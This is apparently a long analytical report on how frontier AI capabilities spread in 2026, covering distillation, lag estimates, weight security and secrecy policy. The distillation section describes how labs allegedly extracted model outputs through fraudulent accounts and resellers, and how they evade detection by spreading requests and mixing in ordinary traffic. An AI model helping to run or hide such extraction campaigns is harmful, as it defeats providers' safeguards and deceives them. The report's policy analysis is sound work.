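The training loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so imitation alone doesn't train the student to surpass it. A developer can go further by keeping only the answers that pass a check, or by training the student on several teachers with different strengths. Using the teacher as a grader may be the most promising method, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. All of these methods take more effort than copying, and followers would depend on them if the leader stopped and no stronger teachers were left to copy.

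Imitation also leaves gaps, because the student sees only the situations that the teacher got into. When it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example of how to recover. A model working for hours on a programming task makes many such mistakes. Epoch AI reports and accepts Lambert's point that reasoning well in many different settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower still needs the compute, practice environments and staff for that.

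### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), all three targeted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming or using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

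The numbers grew quickly. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The later figures below cover different periods, and most come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | More than 151 million, May to July |
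| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | More than 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | More than 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | New campaign alleged |

The seventh company was SenseTime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three generations of Qwen models. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude in its AI research, including to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. This separate benefit could last longer, because a follower can keep using such tools after losing access to the teacher model.

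Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in people believing its account. It says it identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which led to named researchers, but outsiders cannot check this. But other American companies have made similar claims. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions, and in September it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

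The accused companies have said very little. None of the six that the American government named in September responded to The Next Web's request for comment (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in America (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That description of distillation is accurate, but it doesn't answer the charge that the companies used thousands of fake accounts.

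### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. But he accepted that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

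The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the distillers and would create a public list of them. The president could then freeze their American assets, but would not have to. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

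CNAS proposes that the government assure AI companies that they can share warning signs of distillation without breaking competition or privacy law. The companies could then run a shared database of coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, much as technology companies already do for terrorist material. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help identify who is behind the accounts sending those prompts.

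CNAS also proposes punishing the middlemen first, and the Chinese developers later if they do not stop. The government could add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. But the department does not currently treat answers from an AI service as something it controls, so a listed company might still be able to buy them. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would allow a direct ban on serving named companies.

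So far the US government has mostly made accusations rather than imposed penalties. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

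### Keeping distillers out

A single request from a distiller can look just like one from an ordinary customer, so AI companies look for patterns across many accounts. They also check customers' identities more carefully and hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Distillers respond by spreading their requests over more accounts and resellers and mixing them with ordinary traffic. Some make no requests and instead buy resellers' transcripts of other people's conversations.

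American companies also have trouble seeing all of a distiller's activity. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to show their prompts to the model's developer. If a distiller spreads its queries across several such services, each provider sees only some of them.

Defences can still work. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, while blocking harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. Some customers had to change their software. More troublingly, the September advisory suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that innocent customers who came under suspicion would get worse answers and never know. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it had withheld from the general public.

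Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and released its own weights, every other company can learn from those weights, even without direct access to the American model.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people are therefore wrong to treat that progress as proof that chip controls have failed.

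Lambert doubts that distillation is the main driver. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls its benefits "very jagged", meaning it helps a lot with some capabilities and little with others. It helps most where a company has not yet built its own way of training a skill. On this view, distillation is a quick way to fill gaps in a model the company has mostly built itself.

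However, Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, and he thinks data on this scale could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. Even a third of that total would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of the exchanges, or roughly one to four billion tokens, while MiniMax had about 80 percent. The February figures are therefore strong evidence that distillation could have helped MiniMax, but much weaker evidence that it could have helped DeepSeek.

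CNAS's best argument is that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. That shows distillation is worth what they spend on it, which may not be much. CNAS also argues that China has few firms selling expert-written training data, so its developers probably get such data by distilling. But Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms sell training data to Chinese developers, which gives those developers another source.

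A proper test of distillation's effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has what is needed to do it. Comparing benchmark scores doesn't settle the question. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse at abstract puzzles, a pattern that could come from distillation or from a company giving priority to programming.

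ByteDance offers a rough comparison. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation. Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance's Doubao Pro got less out of its training compute than other models did, which fits the idea that distillation saves compute. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only one company and relies on a guess.

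Distillation seems to save Chinese developers some, but not all, of the work of building models, especially in programming and tool use, and they would probably fall further behind without it. The public evidence does not support calling it the core of Chinese AI development, since these developers also design new training methods, run their own reinforcement learning and do many experiments. If Anthropic's October safeguards hold and other American companies match them, the models that Chinese developers train in 2027 will show how much further behind they fall without distillation.

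## How far behind the followers are

Estimates from 2026 put the best followers anywhere from about five weeks to ten months behind the best American models. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the gap was estimated.

### Lag and capability gap

A lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level of ability, and a capability gap is the difference between their abilities on a given day. On a graph of test scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between their lines and the gap is the vertical distance.

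A given lag means a bigger gap when the leader is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits curves to METR's data and puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would raise that ratio to about 2.8.

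Even a single score can give several answers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, then finds the first closed model on public sale that did at least as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was therefore:

- 30 to 60 days behind when Moonshot launched it in October
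- 64 days behind when the weights came out on 4 November
- 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model
- 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on 3 December

A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better, so followers look closest just after a big release.

### Open models against closed ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that it can compare models that were given different tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how sharply its scores rise with capability, then gives each AI model the capability score that best predicts its results. An AI model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score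 50 percent on that test.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models since January 2023. Open models reached the capability levels that both groups had attained an average of 3.5 months later than closed models, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Their capability scores were 7 points lower on average, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

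Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the closed leader had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the gap was 8 points. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and generously counted an open model as caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be higher.

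Because the methods differ, the rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

Raschka's lags at release vary more: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. By 3 December 2026, Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days (almost six months) behind, compared with three months for K3.1 Pro.

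The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. A 2026 comparison of 17 tests set score thresholds on each, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Across about 110 such crossings, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

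### Chinese models against American ones

The best open models are mostly Chinese, so people often treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same thing. Combining the two categories has made little difference to the measurements in 2026. On 20 April, for example, Moonshot released the open Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on the ECI, and Alibaba previewed the closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scores 150.2. But if more Chinese companies withhold their weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4, open models will fall further behind even if Chinese developers do not.

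How far open models lag behind the frontier indicates how soon anyone can have a capability, including people who would misuse it. How far Chinese models lag matters more for what American restraint can change, because a Chinese company could take the lead without publishing its weights.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), produced by the American government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

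scaling01 estimated how far Kimi K3 was behind American models when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. The estimates use two indexes and several methods:

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time since the American models scoring just above and just below K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Distance between trend lines for the two countries | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
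| Forecast of how long after Claude Mythos Preview a Chinese model will match it | – | 8.6 to 11 months |

The last row projects forward from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. It is much less certain than the other rows because it depends on Chinese developers continuing to improve at their recent pace. The trend lines also conflict, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. scaling01 calculated K3's preliminary ECI score from only a few tests.

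### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured the lag in hacking ability most carefully. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The second was a set of simulated computer networks to break into. One takes 32 steps across about twenty machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

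AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the network results because it used only a few networks and nobody was defending them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may look slightly weaker than they are.

The lag has since "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro four months after that model and released the weights a month later.

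Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 160 on a version of the ECI for hacking, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models score 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI's estimate differs from AISI's partly because AISI counted from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI counted back from October.

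A model can be only a few months behind on general ability and still do much worse at a particular skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on general ability at release. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American hacking test, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

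### Why the real lag is probably longer

Nearly all these measurements start from a model's release, but the frontier also includes unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could add another month to the lag. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but until recently they usually released their best ones quickly.

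Developers can also tune their models to public tests, by training on similar questions or by choosing whichever version scores best. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do this more, which would explain why those models do worse on private tests. But private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes set the models up badly. OpenAI has also had access to some questions from one private test, a set of hard mathematics problems.

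The measured lag also depends on the index used. In June 2026, Dborin extended a trend on the Artificial Analysis index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) and projected that the lag of open models would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka used a related index and found a lag of three months.

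Any fixed set of tests also goes out of date, because it no longer measures the difference between the two groups once both score close to 100 percent. SemiAnalysis therefore splits the history into eras and, for each era, uses tests that were hard at the time.

Allowing for all this, the best Chinese models are probably five to nine months behind the best American ones in general ability, and closer in programming. This range is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a couple of months.

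### How long better methods alone would take

Even a nine-month lag is surprisingly short given how little compute the followers have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and everyone's methods become g times more efficient each year. Suppose too that a model's capability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency. After t years the follower's compute does the work of gᵗ times as much, so it reaches the leader's old level when gᵗ = 10:

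t = ln 10 / ln g

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which makes g roughly 3. The follower would then need 2.1 years.

That estimate used models from before 2024, and g has probably risen since. Two models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, scored slightly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a tenth of the training compute. OpenAI first released GPT-4 fifteen months before Gemma 2, which gives g = 6. But it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and counting from then gives 3.5. With AI now doing part of the research, it seems reasonable to put g between 4 and 10 today. Even if g is 10, a follower relying on better methods alone would be a year behind.

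### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of this growing efficiency. (They also count cheaper hardware.)

As a given level of capability gets cheaper, more developers can reach it. This is called the access effect, and Gemma 2 is an example. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year.

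The performance effect is that every developer can do more with the compute it already has. DeepSeek used only about a quarter more training compute for V3.2 in December 2025 than for V3 a year earlier, but V3.2 scores 13 points higher on the ECI. The leader has ten times as much compute and gets the same benefit, so it usually reaches the next level of performance first.

Followers therefore keep reaching levels the frontier has already passed, without necessarily getting closer to it. In the example above, the follower stays 2.1 years behind as long as both developers improve at the same rate.

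### Why the observed lags are shorter

Followers have sometimes matched a leader's model within months, using far less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it on the ECI, well inside the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that it used about one-eleventh as much training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If better methods alone explained the difference in compute, g would have to be well over 100.

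The follower's compute also grows, which the formula leaves out. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the follower's compute grows at that rate, the lag becomes ln 10 / ln(2.5g).

Copying shortens the lag further. If distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective, as in the earlier illustration, the follower has to make up a factor of 2.5 instead of 10.

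| What helps the follower | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better methods | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Better methods and growing compute | 14 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| Better methods, growing compute and distillation | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |

The figures in the bottom row are close to the lags on public tests, and those in the middle row overlap with the lags on private tests. Growing compute and copying could therefore explain the short lags, but this comparison doesn't show that they do. Export controls may have slowed the growth of Chinese compute, and the benefit from distillation is a rough guess.

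Another explanation is that several American companies share their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers, so the compute gap between two companies' training runs can be smaller than the gap between the two countries. Followers also avoid some of the leader's failed experiments. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert credits Moonshot with scaling up methods in areas that were already known, using far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of these advantages would shrink if the leader stopped.

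### AI lags beside nuclear ones

The nuclear lags below start from the first American test of each type of weapon, in July 1945 for the atomic bomb and November 1952 for the hydrogen bomb.

| Technology | Follower | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Atomic bomb | Britain, October 1952 | 7 years |
| Atomic bomb | France, February 1960 | 14½ years |
| Atomic bomb | China, October 1964 | 19 years |
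| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | Britain, November 1957 | 5 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | China, June 1967 | 14½ years |
| Hydrogen bomb | France, August 1968 | Nearly 16 years |
| AI, general ability | Best open models, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| AI, general ability | Best open models, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| AI, public tests | Best open models, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
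| AI, private tests | Best open models, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AI, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| AI, general ability | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 (Raschka) | 6 months |
| AI, hacking | Best open models, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| AI, hacking | Best open models, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

(The Soviet Union had also tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion in August 1953, but it was a less powerful design.)

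These rows are not strictly comparable, because a first working bomb is a fixed target and the AI frontier keeps moving. A country that builds a bomb has reached the target, however far American weapons have advanced in the meantime. An AI developer that is four months behind today has to improve at the leader's pace to still be four months behind next year.

Some AI capabilities can also serve as a fixed target. GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors when OpenAI released it in March 2023. About 14 months later, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, became the first open model to match it on Epoch AI's index. That is a fairer comparison with the Soviet Union's four-year lag on the atomic bomb, and the AI gap still closed more than three times as fast.

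The nuclear lags also include years when governments were not trying to build the weapon or had not decided to pay for it, as in France. The leading AI followers have been trying to catch up throughout.

Being late is also less of a disadvantage with nuclear weapons than with AI. China's bomb came 19 years after the American one and could still deter an attack. An AI model only one year behind the frontier may be useful for many jobs, but it would compete poorly with newer models and might be a weak defence against one used for hacking.

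## Attempts to keep AI secret

When Congress made nuclear information secret in 1946, the American government owned almost everything needed to build a bomb, and no other country had one. Frontier AI models, by contrast, are built by private companies that sell access to them and whose Chinese competitors are only months behind. Making AI as secret as nuclear information would require taking frontier models off the market, which the United States has not tried to do. It has tried or considered smaller measures, including export controls on model weights, better protection against theft, and release to selected users only.

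### The export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the first American export controls on AI weights. They were part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule mainly about advanced chips. The controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting these weights would have required a licence, and officials would have presumed they should refuse it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

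The bureau exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. A licence requirement also could not have recalled files that anyone can download. The bureau exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one too, because an adversary would have no reason to seek them out. Each better open model, wherever it came from, could therefore have made more closed models exempt. Open models are now only months behind closed ones, so a similar rule that judged models by their abilities would protect only closed models released in the last few months.

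Nobody had to comply with the controls on weights. The Trump administration began to withdraw the whole rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the controls were due to take effect, and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Commerce Department promised a replacement.

Even if it had been in force, the rule would have bound only companies that wanted to send their model weights abroad, for example to a foreign data centre. Its licence requirement would not have prevented theft.

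### Protecting weights from thieves

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and disloyal employees |
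| 4 | The most capable states' hacking agencies, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND thought the fifth level would take years of further work and help from the national security agencies. Some of its advice resembles General Groves's precautions on the Manhattan Project. A company should keep its weights in a few closely watched places, give fewer people access to them and look out for disloyal staff. RAND also recommends paying outside experts to attempt a theft, and using hardware that protects the weights even while a model is running.

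Model weights are harder to steal over a network that limits outgoing data because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about 18 days to transfer. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data when it tightened its security in May 2025. Such limits don't help if an employee can copy the weights onto a drive and carry them out.

Anthropic designed its 2025 measures to stop sophisticated criminals but not the most capable states, which puts the measures at around RAND's third level. Outsiders can't say with much confidence which level each company has reached since then. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) points out that AI companies mostly secure and police themselves, and reports that American intelligence officials feared China could steal some of the companies' unpublished work. That suggests the officials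 did not think the companies had reached the top two levels.

### Whether nuclear secrecy law already covers AI

The US government may already have the power to keep some AI models secret, at least those involving nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is "born secret" no matter who works it out. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this rule could cover an AI model. A model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. The government made the same argument about Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

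The Act lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break it, so the government could try to block a model's release. The government could also subpoena a developer for evidence of what its model can do.

Zhang and Henderson think open-weight models carry more legal risk than closed ones. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers that reveal nuclear secrets would be illegal. If anyone who downloads an open-weight model can extract the information, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment the model learned it.

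A conviction also depends on what the developer intended or had reason to believe. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren seemed to assume that a publisher of dangerous information had reason to believe it would do harm. AI companies have warned publicly that their models might help people build nuclear weapons, which makes it easier to argue that they had reason to believe the same. A prosecutor could quote those warnings in court, which would give companies a reason to stop warning the public.

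There are serious legal objections. Warren's ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, and the born-secret doctrine may be unconstitutional. American courts have also treated source code as speech, although they haven't settled whether a file of weights counts. A developer that trained its model to refuse nuclear questions could argue that it had no reason to expect harm.

The Act might even weaken other AI laws. Zhang and Henderson think it may override state rules on nuclear information because it has no clause protecting state laws. Their example is a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties.

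Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. If AI models can soon help ordinary people do the same, governments may do better to concentrate on blocking later steps, such as obtaining plutonium.

Even if courts accepted the whole argument, it would cover only a small part of AI. The Act does not make training methods or hacking skills secret, and it gives the United States no practical way to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. A general born-secret rule for AI would need a new law.

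### Restricted release in 2026

AI companies have gone further voluntarily. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. It gave only selected users access to the model. The announcement pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

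In September OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for its Astra model, which had reached what the company calls a "critical" level of hacking ability. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restricted release can delay the spread of a capability, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected users. Five months later, anyone with enough chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that roughly matched it on the British AI Security Institute's small set of simulated networks.

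Government restrictions are harder to assess because the government keeps them quiet. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. It is AI's closest equivalent to the old Atomic Energy Commission. However, Congress wrote public rules for the Commission, while nobody has explained how officials decide which AI models to hold back.

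### The cryptography findings

In the summer of 2026, AI companies were still publishing attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

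Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was the best time for AI to become good at finding weak cryptographic schemes. The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and it is better to find the weak ones before everyone depends on them.

Other findings stayed private. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break it with enough compute, but had not done so.

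In November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The story relied on unnamed sources (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

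Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography during tests of models that were not yet public. Both companies confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) and announced no pause. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the official post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

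The day before, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued for caution in disclosing such discoveries but against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or in a few AI companies. Although she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, events support her argument. Two American companies found weaknesses independently, and China's MiniMax has reported code-breaking abilities in its M4 model.

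The best argument for a pause is that if American companies find a way to break widely used encryption, a country such as China could steal it and gain an ability it might not have developed for some time. But if the companies stop looking, they won't know which systems most urgently need replacing. Continuing the work in a small group, as the NSA reportedly wanted, seems a reasonable compromise, provided the group can keep its results safe from foreign intelligence agencies.

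### What secrecy costs

Strict secrecy slows research. Restricting what each team could know delayed the Manhattan Project, and the AI Futures Project expects similar delays if governments crack down too hard on leaks from AI companies. If a government moved researchers to an isolated military base and banned phones, many of them would quit. Google DeepMind's much milder publication rules may already have led some staff to leave.

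A more specific drawback of Chen's instruction is that barring researchers from using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption also keeps them from finding the ones that need fixing.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what companies and officials tell them. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, but the government said in a separate statement the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Cryptocurrencies plunged, and an official told people they did not have to hoard food. Releasing more detail might have calmed people but might also have helped attackers.

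The NSA's quiet reviews of unreleased models have a similar problem. Officials may have had excellent reasons to hold back several models, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviews are too strict, too lenient or biased toward some companies. VandeHei nevertheless considers the handling of the cryptography findings "smart, proactive thinking".

### Whether control is pointless

Alec Muffett, a computer security expert, thinks RAND's advice is good security policy but useless for frontier models. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he compares weights with the source code of the Unix operating system, encryption, and copied music and films, all of which companies or governments failed to control.

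The telephone company AT&T owned Unix. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T gave it to them under strict licences. People largely ignored the licences, and enthusiasts copied the code and passed it around. This lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, which anyone could use and change, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out. Muffett concludes from this history that AI companies should share their work as openly as possible and stay ahead by improving faster than everyone else.

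The comparison with Unix source code and records works well for models that companies have already published, but less well for closed ones. Thousands of people had legitimate access to Unix source code, and anyone who bought a record could copy it. A company can keep unreleased weights on a few machines that it controls. Closed models still lead the field, although open ones are close behind.

Programmers wrote Linux as a replacement for Unix, and it succeeded. AT&T could not have prevented this by guarding its own code better. In the same way, perfect security at Anthropic would not stop Moonshot from training its own model.

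Control probably won't last, but even a few months of it can be worth having. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August 2026 letter in which more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, warned that organisations such as hospitals and water companies had only months to prepare for attacks using AI.

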